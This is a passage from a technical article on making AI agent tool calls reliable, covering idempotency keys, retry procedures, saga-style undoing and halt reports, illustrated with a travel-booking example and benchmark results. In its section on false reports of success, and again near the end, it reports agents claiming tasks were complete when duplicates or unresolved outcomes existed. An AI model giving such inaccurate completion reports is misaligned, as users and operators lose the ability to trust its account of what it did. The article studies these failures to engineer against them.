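| Wait 5 minutes, then look up | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then look up | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Offer idempotency keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting did even better than offering keys when the delay was short and known, but even an hour wasn't enough when delays were long and unpredictable. Li chose the range of delays, so the 84% doesn't predict the result at a real airline, but any fixed wait will fail for requests that take longer than the wait.

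### Why a key is enough

Li also proves that idempotency keys solve the problem. The harness can resend a request with the same key until it gets a confirmation, and the action happens exactly once. The proof assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. If a batch stops halfway, repeating it with the same key must finish the remaining part.

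1. The original request, every retry and any copy made by the network carry the same key, so the airline sells at most one ticket.
2. The harness continues until it receives a confirmation, so the airline sells at least one ticket.
3. At most one and at least one together mean exactly one.

The harness can retry without finding out what happened to the first request. If that request arrives after the retry, the airline recognises the key and ignores the request.

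In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. Li then let every write that could create a duplicate accept a key, and changed nothing else. Across the faults in this comparison, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| What happened | Duplicates, normal setup | Duplicates, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| The write ran, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The write ran, but the service returned a server error | 21% | 6% |
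| The request was still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| A batch ran halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used a key in 98% of these episodes without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from missing or new keys. In 432 cases, agents reused the original key to retry a request that was still in flight, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of the retries caused a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

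Li therefore recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

### Retries that the model never sees

Retries in the client software can undo a model's careful behaviour. Li tested a layer that automatically repeated a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a request to slow down. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. If a booking had worked but the reply got lost, the layer sent a second booking before the model could check, and the model received only a single success response.

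Ordinary client software retries timed-out calls by default. AWS says one of its software development kits automatically retries even if no response arrived before the timeout. That is fine for a flight search, but retrying a booking without an idempotency key is dangerous because it could book the flight twice.

Automatic retries are safer if the software adds idempotency keys, as the payment company Stripe's SDKs can. But these keys cover only the retries within one SDK call. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to create and store their own key if their application may call the SDK again or restart. Otherwise, the second call could get a new key and charge the card again.

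Apart from such retries, the choice of harness made little difference. Li ran three commercial harnesses and a minimal one on the same tasks, and their duplicate rates were between 26% and 30%. When all four used GPT-5.6 Sol and every write accepted a key, none produced a duplicate.

### Checking before each retry

Many services don't accept keys, so the harness may have to rely on a lookup. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) presents a wrapper for tool calls that does this lookup automatically. The wrapper handles an ambiguous result as follows.

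1. The wrapper waits, with a longer wait after each attempt.
2. It checks whether the intended result exists. For an invoice, it checks the number and amount as well as whether a record is there.
3. If the result exists, it returns success without retrying.
4. If the result is missing, it sends the call again, with the same key if the service accepts one.
5. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

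The researchers tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer account and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action.

| Faults | Customer, no wrapper | Customer, wrapper | Invoice, no wrapper | Invoice, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
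| Few | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Moderate | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| Many | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

With many faults, the wrapper also raised task success from 64% to 100% for the customer task. But each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the comparison favours the wrapper because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The results therefore show how much harm blind retries do, but are weaker evidence of how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks.

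In LIMBO, Li built a similar wrapper and found that exactly-once success stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. The weaker model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved slightly, from 59% to 62%, and reached 76% when the wrapper also attached keys where possible, waited for slow lookups and blocked retries that it couldn't check.

The fuller version made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling requests that were still in flight. It included a message that the wrapper would check before any identical retry. With this assurance, GPT-6 Sol retried more often and asked the human operator in only 3% of these cases, down from 12%. Duplicates in these cases rose from 50% to 71% because the wrapper couldn't detect requests in flight either. If a harness adds such a check, its message to the model should describe the outcome as unknown and shouldn't suggest that a retry is safe.

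Sometimes it is better not to retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked the result but never resent the call. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. This was a small separate test on one task, so the difference may be due to chance, but the test showed no benefit from retrying.

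### When the wording of a key matters

Keys work only if whoever sends the retry picks the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether models do this. Each test described a timeout during one of four software tasks, such as starting a build or posting a comment. The model then decided once whether to retry with a key, retry without one, wait, stop or leave the matter unresolved.

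A retry counted as justified if it used a valid key for the same action, or if the evidence showed that the first request had not run and could no longer run. Any other retry counted against the model, even if it would have worked by luck.

In the main experiment, the prompt explained exactly how keys worked and gave the original request's key. Some versions also showed a second key, which offered no protection. These versions differed only in how they described the second key. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

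| Description of the second key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The word "recovery" may have suggested that the second key was meant for retries. Similar phrases gave similar results. Luna chose the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the second one a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the prompt used neutral names. The sister models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time in the original test. All the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and using it might have prevented some of Luna's mistakes.

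The order of the options also affected the models' choices in a second experiment, where the prompt offered no key and said little about how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't claim that either behaviour was better, but the order of the options shouldn't affect a decision about a second €420 charge.

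Good single decisions also don't guarantee good behaviour over a whole task. In a further test without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could take many steps, the same model caused duplicates in 65% of episodes with a request in flight. The tasks and settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are still a reason to test retries over complete runs.

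The wording problem doesn't arise if the harness adds the keys and the model never sees them.

### What payment and booking services offer

Payment companies commonly accept idempotency keys but keep them for different lengths of time. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its interface and uses a 30-day window in version 2. At Lead Bank, a key is valid for 48 hours. Adyen promises in *API idempotency* that a client can safely resend a payment after a timeout.

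An idempotency key no longer prevents duplicate calls after it expires. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one. They should look for the payment and contact support if they can't find out what happened.

Real keys also don't always work as Li's proof assumes. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API saves the first response and returns it for every retry, even if it was a server error. If it was, a harness that kept retrying until it got a confirmation would never get one, although the payment might have gone through. Stripe recommends storing the client's own identifier with each payment so that the client can find the payment later. In version 2, the API responds to a retry by trying to finish the failed work and returning an updated response.

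Flight and hotel services are less consistent.

| Service | What it sells | Protection against a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Expedia Group's Rapid | Rooms, cars, flights | The client chooses a reference for each booking and reuses it for retries |
| Duffel | Flights, rooms | Only one attempt for each flight offer |
| Booking.com's Demand API | Rooms, cars | An error for duplicate orders; its order guide describes no key |

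Adrasis' *Idempotency* describes a smaller booking service that does accept a standard key. A retry with the same key returns the original booking if the details match and an error if they have changed.

Expedia Group's booking reference works much like a key. Expedia Group says that 98% of bookings can finish within 30 seconds, although some take up to five minutes. If no answer arrives within 90 seconds, the client should look up the booking by its reference. A "not found" result can mean that the booking failed or is still in progress, so this lookup has the weakness described in Li's first proof. The client then sends the booking again with the same reference, which is safe whether or not the first request ran. If the first request is still in progress, the service returns an error indicating that the booking already exists, and the client can look it up again later.

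Duffel refuses a second attempt to buy the same offer. This stops a simple retry, but the agent could search again and receive a new offer for the same flight. Duffel has an error for duplicate bookings, but it doesn't promise in its documentation to catch every one. So after a timeout, the harness should block any new purchase of that flight, even under a different offer number. The block may have to last a couple of hours, because a confirmed booking can take that long to appear in Duffel's system.

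The harness can also prevent many ambiguous outcomes by waiting longer for the first reply. Duffel says suppliers can take up to 120 seconds and clients must wait at least 130 seconds. Based on Expedia Group's figures, a harness that gave up after 30 seconds would leave about 2% of bookings with an ambiguous outcome.

If the operator charges the user through Stripe and then books with an airline, Stripe's idempotency key prevents a second charge to the user. The airline could still sell the operator two seats if the agent retries the booking.

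### A retry procedure

The harness can combine these rules in one procedure for a write call such as the flight booking.

```
key = the key stored in the intent entry
uncertain = false

repeat at most 3 times:
    if the approval, price limit or key is no longer valid:
        leave the loop

    reply = send the call with the key

    if reply is a confirmation:
        return BOOKED

    if reply is an invalid request or a policy rejection:
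        if uncertain: return UNKNOWN
        return REJECTED, with the reason

    if reply is ambiguous, or says the booking already exists:
        uncertain = true
        wait, then look up the booking
        if the booking exists: return BOOKED

        if the service does not honour the key:
            if the service guarantees a maximum delay:
                wait until the delay and the lookup's lag have passed
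                look up the booking again
                if the booking exists: return BOOKED
                uncertain = false
            else:
                return UNKNOWN

    wait, longer each time, plus a random amount

if uncertain: return UNKNOWN
return FAILED
```

The variable `uncertain` records whether an earlier attempt may have worked. Suppose the first attempt to book a ticket times out and the second returns an error about the passenger's name. Sending a new booking with the corrected name could buy a second ticket, because the first attempt may already have bought one. Stripe likewise requires a client to confirm that the original payment request didn't succeed and isn't still running before it sends a corrected one.

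The limit of three attempts is a choice, and a search could have a higher one. For the flight, more attempts with a valid key do no harm, but each helps less than the last while the user waits. When the procedure returns "unknown", the harness must not start another purchase of the same flight or let the model start one. It must stop or pass the trip to a person.

The procedure uses a stored key because a recalculated one can differ from the original. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent, the type of action, the details and a block of time. If a harness recalculated such a key after a restart, the retry might fall into the next block and get a different key.

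### False reports of success

In LIMBO, agents had to finish with a report that gave the task's status and listed any actions whose outcome was uncertain. In the basic test, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Someone who read only these reports would have had no reason to check for a second charge.

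Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, because when the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw one normal success. But agents that had retried after a timeout knew that the first request might still run, and they could have mentioned it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement, got a timeout, looked for the post, didn't find it and posted again. It reported success before the first post appeared.

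The harness can report such cases more reliably because its log shows every attempt. If the flight needed a retry without a key, the confirmation to the user should mention this, for example: "Your flight is booked. The first attempt timed out, so please check for a second charge." The harness can also look up the user's bookings again some hours later and compare them with the log. This would reveal a second ticket on the same flight even if the network had caused it and no call had returned an error. If the airline allows free cancellation for a short time after purchase, an early check may save the €420.

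## Halting, undoing or handing over an unfinished sequence

Suppose the agent has bought the €420 flight, which is non-refundable, and then finds that every suitable hotel is full. Retrying won't help, because the hotels have given a clear answer. The harness can respond in five ways.

| Response | When it makes sense | On this trip |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and report | More calls could add to the damage, or only the user can weigh the options | Keep the ticket and ask the user |
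| Undo earlier steps | The goal is out of reach, cancelling recovers something, and the agent has permission to cancel | Cancelling frees the seat but returns no money |
| Find another way | An alternative meets the user's conditions | Book a room in the next town for up to €480, if the user agrees |
| Continue independent steps | A step is useful whatever happens to the failed one | Add the flight to the user's private calendar |
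| Hand over | A person has a tool, a permission or information that the agent lacks | A support worker phones hotels that don't take online bookings |

The agent could reasonably look for another room and, if none fits, halt and keep the ticket. The user may still need it, because they may know someone in the city or a room may come free next week. If the ticket is refundable but the right to a refund ends at midnight, waiting for the user until morning could cost €420.

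It isn't always obvious which steps are independent. The calendar service can send the invitation without a hotel booking, but the colleague would then hear about a trip that may not happen. The private calendar entry is harmless because the flight exists and the user can delete the entry.

### What a halt can't stop

To halt a sequence, the harness makes no new calls. It should record the halt outside the agent's state and check for it before every call, so that a restart doesn't resume the trip. It should also cancel unused grants, such as those for the hotel and the invitation.

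None of this affects a request that the harness has already sent. Suppose the harness sends a hotel booking at 10:05:00, the user presses "stop" at 10:05:10, and the hotel books the room at 10:05:20. The halt stops the rest of the sequence, but the user still has the booking. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a harness can't guarantee cancellation of a request that a service has accepted unless the service offers a way to cancel it.

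Cancelling too early can make things worse. If the harness sends a cancellation at 10:05:15, the hotel finds no booking to cancel, and the original request creates one five seconds later. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes the same race in payments, where a charge arrives after its refund. After a halt, the harness should treat the outcome of any call still in flight as ambiguous and resolve it before undoing anything.

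Withdrawing permission has the same weakness. In one of Zhu and colleagues' test cases, permission expired while a request was in flight, and the service didn't check it again before making the change. None of the recovery methods they tested could prevent that unauthorised change.

### The saga method

The standard method for undoing a sequence comes from databases. A long transaction can hold on to data for hours and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution". Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other transactions can use its results before the saga is complete.

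Each step T has a compensation C. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order:

C*ⱼ*₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

For example, suppose the agent books a refundable room, reserves parking under the hotel booking and then fails to get a flight.

1. T₁: book the room. This succeeds.
2. T₂: reserve parking under the room's booking number. This succeeds.
3. T₃: book the flight. This fails.
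4. C₂: cancel the parking.
5. C₁: cancel the room.

The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the room first, the parking service might no longer recognise the booking number.

This sequence has no C₃ because the method assumes that the failed step had no effect. That is true if the airline rejected the booking, but may not be if the request timed out. After a timeout, the harness has to find out whether the ticket exists before it cancels the room.

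### When undoing doesn't work

Compensation can cost as much as it recovers, or more. Cancelling a €390 room for a €50 fee recovers €340. Cancelling the non-refundable flight recovers nothing and loses the seat. The harness should therefore compare what cancelling would recover with what the booking is still worth to the user, which often means asking them.

Other effects, such as the emailed invitation, have no compensation at all, and the agent can only send a correction.

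A compensation is also a write call and can fail like any other. If the hotel doesn't answer a cancellation request, the room may still be booked or may not be. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a new ambiguous outcome. The cancellation therefore needs its own idempotency key, log entries and retry limit. It also needs a person to take over if it hasn't succeeded by the deadline.

Permission to book something doesn't include permission to cancel it. If the flight can't be booked, the user may want to keep the hotel room and travel by train. This is easiest to settle when the user approves the trip. The approval prompt could add: "If the flight can't be booked, the agent will cancel this room." The harness can then create a grant for that cancellation alone, and the gate can check the cancellation the same way it checks a booking.

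### Booking the hotel first

The order of the bookings can prevent much of the damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent can't book any hotel. If it buys the flight first, the expected loss per trip is

0.05 × €420 = €21.

If the agent books the cancellable hotel first, a failed hotel booking stops the trip before the agent has bought anything. If the hotel booking succeeds and the flight booking fails, the agent cancels the room for free. The expected loss from either failure is zero.

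This calculation makes four assumptions:

- The ticket is worthless to the user without a room.
- The free cancellation works, and the agent uses it before the deadline.
- The chance of finding no hotel is the same in either order.
- The fare doesn't rise while the agent books the hotel.

Small departures from these assumptions don't change the answer. If 5% of flight bookings and 2% of hotel cancellations fail, unwanted rooms lose about 0.05 × 0.02 × €390, or €0.39 per trip. The fare would have to rise by an average of €21 during the hotel booking to cancel the advantage. Searching for both before booking either should also lower the 5%, because the agent will know that a room was available a few minutes earlier.

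If neither booking is refundable, the agent should usually start with the one more likely to fail. When the hotel booking has a 5% chance of failing and the flight booking 1%, buying the flight first loses about €21 per trip on average. Booking the hotel first loses about €4, because the agent loses the €390 room only if the flight booking then fails.

The agent should send the invitation last. arc42 advises against putting an irreversible action before the pivot, the point after which a sequence should only go forward. Here the pivot is the flight, and the agent can cancel the hotel and stop at any point before booking it. After that, only the invitation remains, and if it fails, the agent can retry it and has no reason to cancel the trip.

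Some designs still book the flight first, as in the travel example in *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), where the agent books the international flight before the hotel because the hotel dates depend on it. A flight search is enough to fix those dates, so the agent can book the hotel before buying the ticket. An operator who enforces the order of calls with a state machine needs to put the hotel booking first in the state machine too.

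### Holding back irreversible calls

An agent may try to send the invitation earlier than the developer intended. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds such calls back. Its example is a holiday with a refundable flight reservation, a hotel with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email. Each tool has a label that determines how Atomix treats its calls.

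1. Atomix runs reversible calls, such as the reservations, immediately and notes how to undo them.
2. It holds irreversible calls, such as the email, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished and every call has returned, Atomix closes the group to further changes.
4. It checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still unfinished, and then releases the email.
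5. If something fails before the release, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on tasks that failed partway through, for example because of a tool error or timeout. The email should never have gone out in these runs.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
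| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled incorrectly | 300 |

In separate runs where the email should have gone out, every method sent all 500. Two other methods that held the email back also sent none by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, which can be difficult to assign to calendar invitations because the published schemes disagree about how to label them.

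In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. With the older model GPT-4.1, Atomix completed 57% of 30 retail tasks without leaving stray changes, compared with 7% for saga-style compensation. Restoring a checkpoint achieved 53%, so Atomix's clearest advantage over checkpoints is that it doesn't send emails by mistake. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so these results don't measure commercial products.

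Holding back several irreversible calls can't guarantee that they all succeed or all fail. If Atomix held both the non-refundable flight booking and the invitation, it would have to release them one at a time. If it released the invitation first and the booking then failed, the invitation could announce a trip that has no flight. If it booked the flight first and the invitation failed, the user would have a ticket and a colleague who hadn't been told, which is much easier to fix. Atomix stops after repeated failures and records which calls went out.

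### Finding the right cancellation

To undo a booking, the harness needs a record of which tool cancels it and what information that tool requires. SagaLLM was an early proposal for doing this with language models. In its design for travel booking, each booking has a matching cancellation "with applicable fees". The system records how bookings depend on each other, so after a failure it can cancel the affected ones and replan that part of the trip. The user approves the new plan before booking resumes.

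Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting guests to a wedding. In one problem, an accident near the airport tripled travel times at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1, working alone, made a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan the driver would already have arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent record of completed actions to prevent such mistakes. The tests were case studies in scheduling, so they don't show how reliably the system would cancel real bookings.

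*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) presents a more general method for handling errors. RAC records every tool call in a log.

1. If the error looks temporary, RAC retries the call, waiting between attempts.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If there is no working alternative, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates every completed call.
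4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

RAC can find the compensating tool, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`, in the developer's settings or in a note in the tool's description. If it finds none there, it asks a language model. The cancellation also needs the booking reference, which RAC finds in the results of earlier calls using a configured rule or a language model.

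The table compares RAC with SagaLLM and an ordinary agent that had instructions for recovering from failures, on three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention. All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted each problem three times.

| Failure | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
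| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs per problem are too few to rank the systems reliably. Perera and colleagues also couldn't run SagaLLM's published code, so they tested a modified version. On the flight problem, which is closest to the conference trip, RAC failed all three attempts with the stronger model, GPT-5.4. With Gemini, RAC averaged 15 compensations on that problem, although cancelling two bookings should have been enough. If RAC was repeatedly booking and cancelling flights, this would be very expensive with non-refundable fares.

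On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without recovery instructions. A run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no changes behind. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM's success rate was 100%, but it completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. An operator therefore needs to measure both how often an agent avoids stray changes and how often it completes the task.

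Two of RAC's defaults would be risky on the conference trip. RAC undoes everything once it has run out of alternatives, so if no hotel were available, it would cancel the €420 flight for no refund. It also treats a tool without a known compensation as having no side effects. The invitation email has no real compensation, so RAC could treat sending it like running a search. Perera and colleagues defend this default because an agent that stopped whenever it couldn't undo a harmless action, such as printing text, would be unusable. But a travel operator has only a few write tools and can label each one, so the harness can treat any write without a tested compensation as irreversible.

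### Faults halfway through a change

A call that stops halfway is harder to retry or undo. For example, an airline's booking system might cancel a passenger's old seat and then crash before assigning the new one. Repeating the change may fail because the passenger no longer has the old seat, and reversing it may fail because the new one was never assigned.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how recovery depends on when a fault occurs. Each task ran once normally and once with a fault, and a recovery counted only if the agent had completed that task in the normal run. This separates poor recovery from an inability to do the task.

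In the main experiment, published in October 2026, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the reply to a successful write was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of tasks under normal conditions. They recovered in 21% of cases when the harness simply retried, and in 97% when every service honoured idempotency keys.

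The researchers then used these two newer models to compare three moments for the fault on four more complex tasks.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Halfway through | After the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first helped with a half-finished change in only one of four tasks, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and then direct traffic to it. In the other three, the agent couldn't see the partial result or couldn't repair it. In one of these, a leftover lock file blocked every new attempt.

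A harness therefore needs a specific repair procedure for a half-finished change. Without one, it should halt and hand over before it makes the state more complicated. UndoBench didn't test sagas or faults during a compensation, so it can't show how often cancelling earlier steps would have worked.

### Choosing the next step

Stopping immediately after a failure is safe in that the agent can't start anything new, but it can leave useful work undone. Zhu and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with a system that keeps a list of every situation consistent with what it has observed. After a hotel request times out, for example, the booking may exist, may not exist or may still be in progress.

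The system can look something up, make a write call, wait, compensate or hand over. It allows an action only if the action would cause no new violation in any listed situation, however unlikely. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every listed situation and no request still in flight could undo it.

The researchers first tested five ways of choosing the next action, without a language model, on 37 simulated cases.

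| Way of choosing | Certified completions |
|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 2 of 37 |
| Fixed rules that check and wait first | 28 of 37 |
| Fixed rules based on what each service supports | 28 of 37 |
| Pick the best single next step | 28 of 37 |
| Plan several steps ahead | 28 of 37 |

Planning ahead completed no more cases than the fixed rules. It saved 4 of 192 simulated fee units compared with the rules based on each service's features, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total instead of 0.14. Of the nine cases that the four active methods didn't certify as complete, they handed over six and left three unresolved.

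A separate test used two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Both received the same evidence about each case, and in half the runs they also received the planner's recommendation for the next action. They reached 30 certified completions in 58 runs with the recommendation and 9 in 58 without it. The safety check was active in both conditions, so the recommendation mainly helped the models find an allowed action that moved the task forward.

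These results suggest that a small set of rules could be enough to guide recovery on a five-call trip, although the researchers didn't test giving the models advice from rules. Their system also received a complete list of the possible outcomes and delays for each service, which a travel operator wouldn't have. If a real hotel behaves in a way that isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds.

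For the trip, the harness could settle any calls still in progress, look for an alternative within the approved terms, and continue only the steps that are useful on their own. It would cancel a booking only if the user had approved that cancellation and cancelling would recover something. Otherwise it would halt and hand over, much as Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

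### What a halt report contains

Suppose the agent has bought the flight, one hotel hasn't answered a booking request, and the only other hotel with a room within budget is outside the city. The user needs to know what the agent has done, what it hasn't done, what is still unknown, and what they have to decide and by when. "I couldn't complete your trip" would be true but would tell them almost none of this.

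| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Done | Your flight is booked. The airline charged €420, which is non-refundable. |
| Not done | You have no confirmed hotel. Your colleague has not received an invitation. |
| Unknown | A hotel didn't answer our request for a €390 room at 10:05. The room may be booked. We will check again at 12:05. If it is booked, you can cancel free of charge until 4 March. |
| Your decision | By 18:00 today, tell us whether you would accept a €450 room outside the city. We won't book it until we know whether the first room exists. If you don't answer, we will make no more bookings. |

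The report separates "not done" from "unknown" because the user can safely replace a booking that definitely failed, but not one that may still exist. The deadline for the user's answer should come from an actual time limit, such as the end of free cancellation or the expiry of an offer. The report also needs to state what happens if the user doesn't answer, since they may be on a plane.

A support worker who takes over needs more detail. Zhu and colleagues recommend including the exact requests, their known effects, the outcomes not yet ruled out, the unfinished work, the actions still allowed, and the resources already used. For the trip, this means adding the booking references, idempotency keys and approvals from the log, and the €90 that would be left if both the flight and the uncertain room booking went through.

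The harness should fill in these facts from its records. In the 58 runs without advice, Zhu and colleagues' models made 218 false claims that a task was complete, often repeating the claim within a run. A language model can still turn the facts into readable sentences, as long as it can't change a booking's status or an amount.

After a handoff, the agent must not keep working on the same trip, or it might book a room online while the support worker books another by phone. The harness should keep the agent halted until the support worker explicitly returns the trip. The harness must then read all the bookings again before the next call, because the support worker may have changed them.
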